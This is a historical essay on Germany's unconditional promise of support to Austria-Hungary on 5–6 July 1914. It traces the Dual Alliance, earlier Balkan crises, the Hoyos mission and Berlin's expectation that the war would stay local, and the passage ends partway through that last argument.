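# Germany's blank cheque to Austria-Hungary in July 1914 and the risks of backing a reckless junior ally

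## The German-Austrian alliance before July 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb student, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Leaders in Vienna blamed Serbia and wanted to act against it. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised to support whatever they decided to do, even if Russia came in on Serbia's side. Historians call this assurance the "blank cheque". Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

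A blank cheque here means any guarantee that leaves the protected party to choose the action. The guarantor is the stronger party, which promises support and suffers much of the harm if things go wrong, while the junior ally is the weaker party, which decides how to use that promise. In July 1914 Germany was the guarantor and Austria-Hungary was the junior ally. They had been allies for almost thirty-five years.

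### The powers and the people

Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, France and Britain were the five great powers that dominated European politics, though the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online counts Italy as a sixth. Germany, unified only in 1871, was the leading military and industrial power on the Continent. Austria-Hungary consisted of two states with separate prime ministers and parliaments but a shared monarch, army and foreign minister. Germans dominated the Austrian half and Magyars the Hungarian half, and many millions of Slavs lived in both. Russia was Serbia's protector. France had lost Alsace-Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and had been Russia's ally since 1894. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but had not promised to fight alongside either.

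Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, emerged much larger and more confident from the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, in which the Balkan states took most of the Ottoman Empire's remaining European lands and then fought one another over them. Serbian nationalists also wanted Bosnia, which belonged to Austria-Hungary and had a large Serb population. Ministers in Vienna saw this as a threat to the survival of a state with so many Slav subjects.

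Emperor Wilhelm II had the final say on war and peace in Germany. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor since 1909, led the government. Gottlieb von Jagow ran the Foreign Office as state secretary, with Arthur Zimmermann as his deputy. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Great General Staff, was responsible for the war plans, and Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian minister of war, was responsible for the army's readiness.

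Emperor Franz Joseph was eighty-three years old and had been on the throne in Vienna since 1848. Count Leopold Berchtold was his foreign minister, and Berchtold's chef de cabinet, Count Alexander Hoyos, would carry Vienna's request for support to Berlin in July. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, chief of the general staff, had argued for war against Serbia for years. István Tisza, the prime minister of Hungary, was far more cautious, and Berchtold could not easily go to war without his agreement.

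### What the treaty of 1879 required

Otto von Bismarck, Germany's first chancellor, and Gyula Andrássy, then Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, negotiated the Dual Alliance in 1879. Under Article 1 of the text reproduced in *Primary Documents*, if Russia attacked either empire, the other had to come to its aid with its whole military strength, and the two could make peace only together. If any other power attacked, Article 2 required only benevolent neutrality, which means staying out of the war while favouring the ally. If Russia joined that attacker, or threatened the victim with military measures, the full duty to fight applied. The treaty initially ran for five years, then renewed automatically, and was still in force in 1914.

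The terms of the alliance favoured Austria-Hungary. Germany had promised to fight Russia, the enemy Austria-Hungary feared. Germany's most likely enemy was France, but Austria-Hungary owed it only neutrality in a war against France alone.

Neither article obliged Germany to join a war that Austria-Hungary began. In the preamble to the *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, the two emperors promised never to let their "purely defensive agreement" turn aggressive in any direction. The difficult case, which came up in 1914, was one in which Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia and Russia then attacked Austria-Hungary to save Serbia. Read literally, Article 1 would require Germany to fight, since Russia would have attacked one of the two empires.

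According to Günther Kronenbitter's *Introduction* to the alliances of the period in 1914-1918-online, Bismarck made clear in the 1880s that the alliance would oblige Germany to fight only if Austria-Hungary had cleared its actions with Berlin beforehand and the Russian attack counted as "unprovoked". Without those conditions, Austria-Hungary could have drawn its stronger ally into a war. They also gave Bismarck a say in Austria-Hungary's Balkan policy and allowed him to decline to support its adventures.

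Bismarck had other reasons for wanting a purely defensive treaty with Austria-Hungary. *After Sarajevo* (Zagare, 2009) describes two dangers that Russian pressure in the Balkans created for Germany. If Austria-Hungary resisted, Germany might find itself at war with Russia. If Austria-Hungary gave way, it might join an anti-German alliance with Russia or, worse, France. A promise to protect Austria-Hungary against Russian attack addressed both dangers, and because it did not support Austrian expansion, Bismarck could still win Russia back. He did so in 1881, when he revived the league of the three emperors, and again in 1887 with the secret Reinsurance Treaty. In that treaty, Germany and Russia promised each other benevolent neutrality in a war with a third great power and agreed to try to keep any such war local (German History in Documents and Images, *Secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia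 (June 18, 1887)*). The promise of neutrality had exceptions, and in effect, according to Zagare, Germany would stay neutral if Austria-Hungary attacked Russia. For three years Germany had a treaty with each of the two rivals, and neither could count on German help if it attacked the other.

This system began to break down in 1890, when Wilhelm II forced Bismarck out and the new government let the Reinsurance Treaty lapse. The rule that Vienna must ask first was also fragile. It was a chancellor's interpretation and appeared in none of the alliance treaty's five articles, so a later ruler could drop it without changing the text. Kronenbitter notes that Wilhelm II did this on several occasions before 1914, giving up Germany's right to judge whether an Austro-Hungarian move that might bring on war with Russia was appropriate.

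### Entrapment, abandonment, moral hazard and risk transfer

Scholars of alliances call what Bismarck feared entrapment, which happens when an ally draws a state into a conflict over interests that the state does not share, or shares only in part. In a similar way, a person can be drawn into a pub fight because a friend started an argument and is losing.

Abandonment happens when an ally fails to give expected support or joins the other side. Guarantors tend to worry about entrapment and junior allies about abandonment, though a guarantor with few other allies has reason to worry about both. A firmer promise eases the junior ally's fear of abandonment but raises the guarantor's risk of being drawn into its ally's conflict, while a looser promise does the reverse.

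Moral hazard, a term from insurance, is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. A driver with full cover on a hire car might squeeze it into a parking space he wouldn't try with his own.

Risk transfer is an arrangement in which one party chooses a risk and another bears much of the loss. For example, a daughter opens a café with a bank loan that her parents have guaranteed. She chooses the location and sets the prices, but if the café fails, the bank turns to her parents for repayment. If she is as careful as she would be with her own savings, there is risk transfer without moral hazard.

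Under Bismarck's reading of the Dual Alliance, Austria-Hungary would have faced the consequences alone if it provoked a war, so the treaty gave it little reason to be bolder. Without his conditions, Vienna could take a risk whose consequences would fall heavily on Germany. Even then, the comparison with the hire car is imperfect, because Austria-Hungary would also be in the war and could lose everything.

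### German support from 1908 to June 1914

The help Vienna could expect from Germany depended less on the treaty than on how Berlin acted in a crisis. Between 1908 and June 1914, Vienna had four German responses to judge by, and they were inconsistent.

The Bosnian crisis began in October 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, which it had administered since 1878 but which still legally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Serbia mobilized its army and demanded compensation, and Russia called for an international conference. The annexation surprised the German government, and many in Berlin doubted its wisdom, but Germany backed it. According to the account that Zagare draws on, German policymakers felt they had no choice because Germany was by then isolated and depended on its ally. In March 1909 Germany presented Russia with what amounted to an ultimatum, and Russia had to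 abandon Serbia. That year the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, described the relationship with Austria-Hungary as *Nibelungentreue*, after the warriors of a medieval German epic who stay loyal to one another until all of them are dead.

Vienna could conclude from this that Germany would support a fait accompli even if Berlin had not been properly consulted, which was the reverse of Bismarck's rule. As Kronenbitter observes, Bülow's talk of a special Germanic bond also narrowed Berlin's freedom of action somewhat, since a government that has publicly praised its unconditional loyalty will find it awkward to attach conditions later.

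Germany's second answer, by contrast, was to withhold support. In November 1912, during the First Balkan War, Serbian troops reached the Adriatic coast and occupied the port of Durazzo, now Durrës in Albania. Austria-Hungary was determined to keep Serbia away from the sea, and Russia backed Serbia. Zagare says that German policymakers declined an Austrian request for military support if needed. John Röhl, in Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014), writes that Germany had already decided to back Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia over Serbia, but changed course on 8 December when Britain threatened to intervene. In his account, this withdrawal of support dissuaded Vienna on 11 December from attacking Serbia. Röhl's version fits better with Vienna's later behaviour. Kronenbitter too writes that Germany abandoned Vienna as soon as the crisis with Russia escalated, and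 a plain refusal at the outset would hardly have left that impression.

Vienna learned that Germany might not keep a promise of support when Austria-Hungary needed it. Berchtold and his colleagues also saw that they would not move against Serbia without such a promise, so Berlin could stop them by withholding it.

Germany backed Austria-Hungary again in October 1913. Serbia had kept troops in Albania, a new state whose independence the great powers had guaranteed, and had answered Vienna's complaints evasively for weeks. On 18 October Berchtold sent an ultimatum that gave Serbia eight days to withdraw, and Wilhelm II and Zimmermann made their support plain. Serbia could not count on Russia this time and gave way on 20 October. Officials in Vienna concluded that Serbian leaders ignored polite requests and yielded to threats. The episode also suggested that a short ultimatum with visible German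 support could work. The evidence for these conclusions was thin, because Serbia's position in Albania was weak in international law and a demand to leave someone else's territory was much easier to accept than one affecting its own.

In his last answer before the assassination, Wilhelm II neither promised Austria-Hungary full support against Serbia nor ruled it out. He visited Franz Ferdinand at Konopischt, the archduke's castle in Bohemia, from 12 to 14 June 1914. According to Skřivan (2014), in *On the edge of the precipice of war*, the two men touched on Serbia only marginally, and the emperor was evasive when the question arose whether Austria-Hungary could count on full German support in a war with Serbia. *This Day In History* agrees on the outcome. It adds that Franz Ferdinand seems to have been seeking a pledge on Franz Joseph's behalf, like the one Wilhelm had given in November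 1912, and that Wilhelm resisted.

In 1916 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed claimed that Wilhelm and Franz Ferdinand had used the Konopischt meeting to agree on a war and a new map of Europe. Skřivan dismisses the story. The house party had about thirty guests, many of them women, the two men were alone together only briefly, and Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy, was the only important senior officer who attended.

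Berchtold came to the castle the day after Wilhelm left and, in Skřivan's judgement, was probably disappointed to find no clear German promise. He asked one of his officials, Franz von Matscheko, for a memorandum that would convince Berlin of the danger in the Balkans. Matscheko proposed diplomatic remedies, such as making Romania declare where it stood and bringing Bulgaria closer to the alliance, rather than war. To persuade the Germans, he closed by arguing that Russia was encircling Austria-Hungary to stop Germany from resisting Russian supremacy, and that Germany was therefore in as much danger as its ally. Berchtold was still working on the draft when news of the assassination in Sarajevo arrived.

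### Why each ally worried about the other

Germany had grown gradually more isolated since 1890. After Germany let the Reinsurance Treaty with Russia lapse, Russia formed an alliance with France in 1894. Britain, which German leaders had hoped to win over, was alarmed by their battleship programme and settled its quarrels with France and then Russia. Germany's other nominal allies were Italy, which had joined it and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance of 1882, and Romania, which had attached itself a year later. But both had claims on Austro-Hungarian territory where their own nationals lived, and by 1914 neither seemed dependable. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014), the Triple Alliance shrank at decisive moments to the Dual Alliance of Germany and Austria-Hungary.

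Germany could lose Austria-Hungary as an ally in two ways. Austria-Hungary might come to terms with Russia, which the treaty of 1879 had helped to guard against, or it might decline until its friendship was worth little. The second danger looks more realistic for 1914, because Russian and Austro-Hungarian aims clashed so directly in the Balkans. By early summer, according to Kronenbitter, the Germans broadly shared the view of Austria-Hungary's foreign office that the monarchy would sooner or later cease to be a great power without a diplomatic coup in the Balkans. Russia's rearmament made the prospect of facing the Franco-Russian alliance alone worse every year. German governments therefore faced the dilemma Zagare identifies, in which supporting Austria-Hungary against Serbia risked war and refusing risked breaking the alliance. He adds that until 1914 German policy was concerned less with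 particular Balkan issues than with keeping Austria-Hungary a functioning ally.

Rauchensteiner is not persuaded by the view, common among Germans after the defeat of 1918, that blind loyalty to Austria-Hungary had dragged their country into disaster. He argues that Bismarck and his successors wanted the alliance for Germany's own purposes, and that if anyone deserves blame, it is those who extended the alliance rather than those who first made it. His objection is fair, because Germany had a large interest in the survival of Austria-Hungary, even though it did not share its ally's quarrel with Serbia.

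Vienna's doubts about Germany predated the disappointment of 1912. Rauchensteiner records resentment of Berlin's attempts to interfere in the monarchy's internal affairs, especially to stop it from giving more weight to the interests of its Slav peoples. By the spring of 1914 the complaints were about Germany's lack of resolve. On 8 May Count Szápáry, the ambassador in St Petersburg, wrote in a confidential dispatch quoted by Skřivan that Germany had lost its standing in Russia through years of weakness under Bethmann Hollweg. Count Czernin, the envoy in Bucharest, wanted Berlin to understand that Serbia and Romania might tie down the whole Austro-Hungarian army, leaving Germany to fight Russia and France alone.

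The two chiefs of staff also disagreed about whose army should bear the early losses. When Conrad met Moltke at Karlsbad, a Bohemian spa, on 12 May, he asked how long Germany would need before it could turn its main forces against Russia. Moltke replied that he hoped to defeat France within six weeks, or at least to be far enough along by then to start moving troops east. Conrad understood that his army would face the Russians without adequate German help for at least six weeks. Vienna's Balkan policy could draw Germany into a war with Russia, and Germany's war plan would then leave Austria-Hungary to face the first Russian attack. The two general staffs had shared only very general ideas of how they would fight together.

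Berlin gave few signals in the days after the assassination. Wilhelm II did not attend Franz Ferdinand's funeral, and the German ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, was reserved and had no instructions. Rauchensteiner writes that Vienna knew almost nothing of Berlin's attitude before Hoyos left for Germany. With December 1912 in mind, Berchtold needed German approval before he moved against Serbia, in a form that Berlin would not withdraw once Russia objected.

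## What Germany promised on 5 and 6 July 1914

### Mixed signals from Berlin, 28 June to 4 July

When Princip shot Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, Matscheko had almost finished a memorandum for Berlin. Gooss (1919), in *Das Wiener Kabinett und die Entstehung des Weltkrieges*, compared its drafts in the files of the Austro-Hungarian foreign ministry. In two early versions, the later finished on 24 June, Matscheko still allowed for better relations with Serbia. Romania, which was friendly with Serbia, could try to change Serbia's attitude, and Vienna would respond with political and economic concessions. Berchtold then had the passage on Romania rewritten without this offer. In the final version, Austria-Hungary would stop relying on Romania and make a treaty with Bulgaria instead.

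After the murder the ministry added a postscript, which it began by stating that the memorandum had just been finished when the news came. In January 1919 someone with inside knowledge claimed in a Viennese newspaper that the final editing took place after 28 June, and Gooss could neither confirm this nor rule it out. If it is true, the murder may explain why the offer to Serbia was dropped. The postscript left no room for such an offer, since in it the ministry called the conflict with Serbia unbridgeable and wrote that the monarchy had to tear apart the threads its enemies were weaving into a net above its head.

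Tschirschky at first advised Vienna against acting hastily. On 30 June he told Berlin that even moderate people there wanted to settle accounts with the Serbs once and for all, and that he was taking every opportunity to warn them, quietly but seriously, against hasty steps (Tschirschky, 1914, *Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum, July 1914*). He thought the Austrians should first decide what they wanted, because he had heard only vague ideas, and should take Italy and Romania into account.

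Wilhelm II wrote his reactions on the report. Next to the remark about settling accounts he put "Now or never!" Tschirschky's warnings made him furious. He asked who had authorised them, called them "utterly stupid" and wanted the ambassador to stop giving them. He wrote that it was for Austria alone to decide what to do, and that if things went wrong later, people would say Germany had been against it. He also wrote that the Serbs had to be dealt with as soon as possible. Wilhelm wrote these notes for his own officials, so he was not flattering an ally. They show that even before anyone from Vienna had asked him for anything, he wanted Vienna to make the decision and to act quickly.

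On 2 July Berchtold complained to Tschirschky that Germany had not always given the support it repeatedly promised during the Balkan Wars. According to the Austrian record that Gooss summarises, Tschirschky replied, speaking privately, that people in Vienna talked a lot about ideas but never drew up a definite plan of action, and that Berlin could fully support them only if they did. He also thought it risky to start a war with Serbia without being sure of Italy and Romania. Berchtold avoided committing himself, saying that Vienna would decide how far to go when the time came and that the question of what to do with Serbia after a victory could wait. He did not want to ask Italy beforehand either, because he expected it to demand the Albanian port of Valona in return.

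At about this time, Tschirschky also assured Franz Joseph that Germany would stand firmly behind Austria-Hungary if its vital interests were at stake. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War* (first published in 1969), supposes that the ambassador had heard of Wilhelm's displeasure. But Tschirschky had reported on this audience by 2 July, only two days after his cautious dispatch, which left little time for a rebuke to reach him.

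In Berlin, Zimmermann was still advising caution on 4 July. He told Count Ladislaus von Szögyény-Marich, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, that he would find energetic action against Serbia quite understandable, but he recommended great care and advised against humiliating demands.

That same day an official in Vienna wrote up a second-hand report with a very different message. Tschirschky had supposedly told an informant that Germany would support the monarchy through thick and thin, whatever it decided, and that the sooner it struck, the better. Gooss could not tell whether the ambassador had said this. Berchtold agreed to have the report sent to Franz Joseph and Tisza, and Gooss infers that Berchtold's ministry most wanted to win over these two men.

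### What Hoyos carried to Berlin

Wilhelm had planned to come to Vienna for the funeral, and Franz Joseph had hoped to discuss the political situation with him there. When Wilhelm cancelled, Franz Joseph decided to send the memorandum with a personal letter, which Berchtold's office drafted on 2 July.

In the letter, Franz Joseph blamed the murder on agitation by Russian and Serbian Pan-Slavists, who wanted to unite the Slav peoples. He called it a well-organised plot with links to Belgrade, though he admitted that the Serbian government's complicity would probably be impossible to prove. He wrote that Austria-Hungary would aim to isolate Serbia and make it smaller, and that peace would be possible only once Serbia was no longer a political power in the Balkans. He did not want the "criminal agitation" in Belgrade to go unpunished.

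Neither document contained an open request for backing in a war. The only immediate step Franz Joseph named was to strengthen the Bulgarian government, and most of the memorandum was about Romania, Bulgaria and Russian plans for a new league of Balkan states. But Austria-Hungary would have found it hard to make Serbia smaller, or to remove it as a political power, without using force, so anyone who took the letter seriously had to consider war.

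Tisza thought the letter was too strong and worried that it would frighten Berlin. On the morning of 5 July he telegraphed Berchtold to suggest cutting the word "unpunished" and saying merely that Serbia should be "forced to give up its aggressive activity". But the letter had left Vienna the evening before.

Berchtold's ministry had first planned to send an ordinary courier, but instead sent Hoyos, one of its leading advocates of war. Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War*, writes that Hoyos meant to use the trip to pass on personal messages and to learn what the Germans were thinking. Gooss found no record of any special mission and concluded that Hoyos had given only his own opinions. The lack of a record is weak evidence, because spoken instructions leave no file, and Gooss admits in his preface that much of the diplomacy was oral. Rauchensteiner says that Hoyos did have one instruction,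 which was to explain that Vienna would not tell Italy of its plans.

Hoyos arrived on Sunday 5 July, gave the papers to Szögyény and went to see Zimmermann. According to Rauchensteiner, Zimmermann apparently put the likelihood of war at 90 per cent if Austria-Hungary took action against Serbia. When Hoyos said that Vienna would not accept the murder without acting, Zimmermann replied that the Germans had been rather afraid of this.

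### Szögyény's telegram of 5 July

Meanwhile, Szögyény took the letter and the memorandum to Wilhelm, who had invited him to lunch at the Neues Palais in Potsdam. Szögyény telegraphed his report to Vienna at 7.35 that evening. According to *The “Blank Check”* (Szögyény-Marich, 1914), Wilhelm gave him one answer before lunch and a different one afterwards.

Before lunch Wilhelm read both papers carefully. He said he had expected firm action against Serbia, but that what Franz Joseph had written meant he had to reckon with a serious complication in Europe. He therefore would not give a definite answer until he had consulted Bethmann Hollweg. This was sensible, because Wilhelm had seen the danger of a wider war and the chancellor was constitutionally responsible for policy.

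After lunch Szögyény stressed again that the situation was grave. Wilhelm then authorised him to tell Franz Joseph that "in this case, too" Austria-Hungary could count on Germany's full support. Gooss comments that this phrase is not very precise. "This case" might mean action against Serbia alone or the European complication that had worried Wilhelm before the meal. Wilhelm's later remarks about Russia make the wider meaning more likely.

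Wilhelm repeated that he had to consult Chancellor Bethmann, but added that he did not have the slightest doubt Bethmann would agree, especially about action against Serbia. Berchtold had little reason to treat the consultation as a real condition, since Wilhelm expected agreement and let the ambassador report the promise that evening.

Wilhelm said that he had been prepared for Russian hostility for years, and that Germany would stand by Austria-Hungary with its usual loyalty even if it came to war with Russia. Under the treaty of 1879, Germany had to fight Russia only if Russia attacked, but Wilhelm promised support in a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia without specifying who had to start it. He thought that Russia was not ready for war and would think hard before fighting, so he probably did not expect to have to keep this part of his promise.

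Finally, Wilhelm wanted Vienna to act soon. In the English translation by German History in Documents and Images, he saw "no need to wait patiently", which sounds like permission. Rauchensteiner's version in *The First World War*, that there should be no delay, sounds more like advice. The German phrase can mean either, but the rest of the telegram favours the stronger reading. Wilhelm said that if Vienna really thought a military operation necessary, he would regret Austria-Hungary's not using such a favourable moment. The decision remained with Vienna, but Wilhelm had made clear to Franz Joseph and Berchtold that he hoped for prompt military action.

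### The consultations at Potsdam

Wilhelm summoned Bethmann from his country estate, and they talked later on 5 July. After the war Bethmann recalled that Wilhelm had received him and Zimmermann in the palace park with nobody else present. In his account, which Jarausch quotes, Wilhelm said that Germany should not advise its ally how to respond to the murder. He also said that Germany should use every means to keep the quarrel with Serbia from becoming an international conflict, but that Franz Joseph should know Germany would not desert him. Bethmann wrote that he had shared these views.

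Wilhelm also consulted the soldiers who were available: Falkenhayn, the minister of war; Moriz von Lyncker, the head of his military cabinet; and Hans von Plessen, his adjutant general. Plessen recorded in his diary the prevailing opinion that the sooner the move against Serbia came, the better, and that Russia would not intervene. Falkenhayn, however, wrote to Moltke that the chancellor seemed to share his doubt that the Austrians were serious about their forceful language. He added that the next few weeks would not bring a decision. If Falkenhayn read him correctly, Bethmann may have found it easier to promise support because he doubted that Vienna would use it.

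Plessen's diary is better evidence than Bethmann's account, because Plessen wrote it on the day, while Bethmann was defending his conduct after a lost war. The diary supports Szögyény's report that Wilhelm wanted quick action. Bethmann may still be right that Wilhelm hoped to keep the conflict from spreading, but neither of Szögyény's reports contains this wish, so Vienna did not receive it as a condition.

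The talks on 5 and 6 July were only a few informal conversations, and nobody kept minutes. A story later spread that a formal crown council had met at Potsdam on 5 July and planned the war, with Conrad, Tisza and an Austrian archduke present. A Reuters report repeated it as late as February 1919. Gooss and Jarausch both reject the story.

Several people who should have had a say were missing. Moltke, who was responsible for the war plans, heard about the talks by letter. Jarausch says Jagow was on his honeymoon, while Rauchensteiner says he was back in Berlin and talking to Hoyos. Szögyény's report of 6 July favours Jarausch, since it names only Bethmann and Zimmermann. Wilhelm had already given his word when Bethmann arrived, so the chancellor could have disagreed only by asking him to take it back. Jarausch says this commitment prejudiced the issue. Italy and Romania, whose conduct would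 matter in any war, knew nothing of the discussions.

### Bethmann's confirmation on 6 July

Historians give different dates for the chancellor's confirmation. Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, writes that Bethmann assured Szögyény of German support later on 5 July. Jarausch puts the conversation on the following morning. The documents show that 6 July is correct. On the evening of 5 July, Szögyény wrote that he would be able to speak to the chancellor the next day. He telegraphed the results to Vienna at 5.10 p.m. on 6 July, and Bethmann wrote in a telegram of the same date that he had replied to the ambassador "today". Gooss, who worked from the Austrian files, places the meeting in the afternoon, which fits the time of Szögyény's telegram.

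Hoyos and Zimmermann were also present. Bethmann began with the Balkan proposals and accepted Vienna's plan to bring Bulgaria into the alliance. He said he had always advised Vienna to get along with Serbia but now saw that this was almost impossible. Vienna had to judge what to do about Serbia, he said, and could count with certainty on Germany as its ally and friend whatever it decided. This promise was broader than Wilhelm's the day before and no longer depended on anyone else's approval.

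According to Szögyény, Bethmann too regarded immediate action against Serbia as the best solution to Austria-Hungary's difficulties in the Balkans, and thought the present moment more favourable than a later one. Bethmann was more guarded in Hoyos's report for Franz Joseph, quoted by Rauchensteiner. Hoyos wrote that the chancellor did not think it was Germany's business to give advice about Serbia, and said only as his personal opinion that, if war was inevitable, now was better than later.

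Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg then told Tschirschky, his ambassador in Vienna, that Wilhelm could not interfere in the dispute with Serbia because it was outside his competence (*Telegram to the German Ambassador at Vienna*, 1914). But he said Franz Joseph could rely on Wilhelm to stand faithfully by Austria-Hungary, as his alliance and old friendship required.

Jarausch reports that Zimmermann drafted this telegram and that Bethmann struck out a promise to support Austria-Hungary "in all circumstances". The phrase does not appear in the published English text, which the editor shortened only in the part about the Balkan alliances. This is consistent with Jarausch's account but does not prove it, because the finished telegram does not show what was in the draft. The evidence for the deletion is Jarausch's reading of the document in the German Foreign Office's archive, which there is no obvious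 reason to doubt.

Removing the phrase made a small but real difference, because it tied German support to the obligations of the alliance, which was defensive. But Bethmann had sent the telegram for Tschirschky's "personal information and guidance", and Vienna had already received, or was about to receive, Szögyény's version, which promised support for any decision. Hoyos later wrote that he travelled home "in high spirits".

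### How reliable the Austrian record is

Most of what we know about Wilhelm's words at lunch comes from Szögyény. Gooss thought the old ambassador wrote imprecisely and liked stock expressions of enthusiasm, such as repeatedly telling Vienna that the Germans "completely" agreed. Such a reporter might well make a friendly conversation sound like a firmer commitment than it was. Jarausch suspects that Szögyény worded his report of 6 July to strengthen the war party in Vienna.

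Even so, German sources confirm the main points. Wilhelm's notes on Tschirschky's report show that he wanted the Serbs dealt with quickly and thought the decision was Austria's alone. Plessen recorded the same wish for speed. Bethmann's telegram confirms the promise to stand by the ally and the refusal to interfere. In his reply to Franz Joseph on 14 July, which reached Berchtold on the 18th, Wilhelm declined to take a position on the dispute between Vienna and Serbia but repeated that he and his empire would stand faithfully at Franz Joseph's side. None of these German texts contains the explicit sentence about a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia. Szögyény is the only source for it, although a promise of loyalty to an ally whose great enemy was Russia would mean little if it excluded such a war.

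Vienna's use of the promise also depended more on Szögyény's report of Wilhelm's words than on the exact words themselves. Even if the ambassador exaggerated, Berlin still had to deal with an ally that had his telegram as a record of the promise.

### How unconditional the promise was

A guarantor can limit its risk by attaching terms to its promise. Six terms would have been useful to Germany in July 1914: a defined trigger, agreed aims, a deadline, a veto over the text of any demands, a duty for Vienna to keep Berlin informed, and a way for Germany to withdraw. Germany's promise made none of these binding on Vienna.

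The treaty of 1879 had a trigger, an event that would bring the guarantor in. But Wilhelm promised help in any war between Austria-Hungary and Russia, and Bethmann promised support for any decision about Serbia. Bethmann's reference to the obligations of the alliance comes closest to a trigger, but he made it in his telegram to Tschirschky, and Szögyény did not report it as a limit.

The two governments also did not agree on what they wanted to achieve. When the Germans asked what should happen to Serbia after a victory, Hoyos told them that Romania and Bulgaria could divide it. He had no authority to say this, and Tisza later rebuked him severely. Hoyos claimed afterwards that any clear aim would have satisfied the Germans. On 2 July Tschirschky had told Berchtold, though only privately, that full German support would require a definite plan, but Wilhelm gave full support on 5 July without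 one.

Wilhelm and Bethmann both wanted prompt action, but they set no date after which the promise would lapse. Hoyos said only that the war would begin sooner or later. If Vienna took several weeks, the favourable moment might pass and Germany would still be committed.

No ultimatum existed on 6 July, so Berlin had no text to reject, but it could have asked to approve any demands before Vienna sent them. On 4 July, Zimmermann had advised against making humiliating demands. Neither Szögyény nor Rauchensteiner reports that anyone repeated this advice during the two days of talks, and Bethmann called the dispute Vienna's affair.

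Germany attached no conditions to a war with Serbia, though it was willing to set them on other matters. Wilhelm distrusted the king of Bulgaria and accepted a treaty with him only if it was not directed against Romania and Romania was told about it. Bethmann insisted on the same point and urgently warned Szögyény against any plans in Albania that might damage relations with Italy.

When Hoyos went to Berlin, Vienna had not yet decided what action to take. His mission therefore fell short of Bismarck's rule that Vienna must ask first, because Bismarck had wanted to judge the action itself. Bethmann did not ask Berchtold to come back with the details, and Berchtold did not undertake to do so. On giving notice, they agreed only that Vienna need not tell Italy or Romania in advance of any action against Serbia.

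The last term is a way out, which Germany had for about a day because Wilhelm wished to consult the chancellor. After that, neither man named any event that would end the commitment, such as a British threat to join the war or a failure to show that Serbia was responsible for the murder. Germany could still break its word, as it had in December 1912, but a second retreat might have ended the alliance. Bethmann may have hoped to keep some room for manoeuvre when he crossed out "in all circumstances", but he made that change in a telegram to his own ambassador.

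## Why Berlin expected the war to stay local

When Wilhelm II and Bethmann promised to support Austria-Hungary, they accepted that Russia might fight, but most of the men around them did not expect it to. They thought Austria-Hungary could fight Serbia while the other great powers stayed out, an aim German officials called localization. Nobody in Berlin set out the reasoning for it on 5 or 6 July, although it must have taken shape around then. Jarausch points out that an instruction on localization, which Jagow sent to London on 12 July, had been drafted by 7 July.

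The letters and conversations of German officials from that month contain an argument with five premises:

1. Austria-Hungary would attack Serbia at once, while Europe was still in shock over the murder.
2. It would win quickly. The other powers would then face a fait accompli, a completed action that they could only accept or fight to reverse.
3. Russia was not ready for war, and the Tsar would not defend people who murdered royalty.
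4. France and Britain did not want war either and would restrain Russia.
5. Firm German support for Austria-Hungary would itself deter Russia.

Austria-Hungary had to win quickly, because a slow war would give the other powers time to step in. Russia's weakness, pressure from its friends and fear of Germany were separate reasons for it to stay out, and one of them alone might have been enough.

### What the Bavarian diplomats heard

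Much of the evidence comes from the diplomats of Bavaria, a kingdom within the German Empire that still had its own envoys in Berlin and Vienna. Hans von Schoen, the Bavarian chargé d'affaires in Berlin, wrote the most important report on 18 July, after talking to Zimmermann, the Foreign Office's specialists on the Balkans and the Triple Alliance, and the counsellor of the Austro-Hungarian embassy. Schoen wrote that Berlin had agreed without hesitation to any action Vienna chose, even at the risk of war with Russia, and he already called this a *Blankovollmacht*, a blank authority.

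In November 1918 Kurt Eisner, the revolutionary prime minister of Bavaria, published Schoen's report with heavy cuts and attributed it to Schoen's superior, Count Lerchenfeld. Dirr (1925), in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*, printed the cut and full versions side by side. Eisner had kept the sentence about war with Russia and left out most of what Schoen wrote about keeping the war local. In a 1919 article that Dirr summarises, Schoen protested that the cuts had distorted his meaning, and the full text supports him.

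Zimmermann answered Eisner within days, in a newspaper interview that Dirr also reprints. He denied that Germany had given a blank authority, said it had merely not advised Vienna against acting, and thought the Bavarian diplomat had known too little to give a reliable picture. The denial is hard to reconcile with Bethmann's assurance that Vienna could count on Germany whatever it decided. Zimmermann's doubt about how much the Bavarians knew is more plausible. On 9 July another chargé d'affaires, Soden, reported after a talk with him that Berlin would support Vienna if asked (Dirr). Vienna had asked four days earlier and already had its answer, so Zimmermann had evidently not told Soden everything. He was more open by 18 July, since Schoen knew about Hoyos, the emperor's letter and the memorandum.

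### A quick attack and a quick victory

Berlin had some grounds on 5 July for expecting Vienna to act soon. Franz Joseph's letter and Hoyos's remarks both pointed towards war, and Berchtold's short ultimatum over Albania had worked in October 1913. According to Mulligan, one of the German leaders' faulty assumptions was that Austria-Hungary was ready to start a war immediately.

But the same leaders were not sure that Vienna would act at all. Falkenhayn doubted that the Austrians meant what they said, and Bethmann seemed to doubt it too. Zimmermann told Soden that the moment was very favourable for a *Rachezug*, a campaign of revenge, but doubted that Vienna would decide on one. Ten days later he and Jagow still had doubts. Berlin was therefore counting on speed from a government it thought indecisive, and nobody asked that government for a timetable. Schoen reported on 23 July that Austria-Hungary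 needed 12 to 16 days just to mobilize (Dirr). Even if Vienna had sent its demands to Serbia as soon as Hoyos came home, its army could hardly have attacked in strength before about 20 July.

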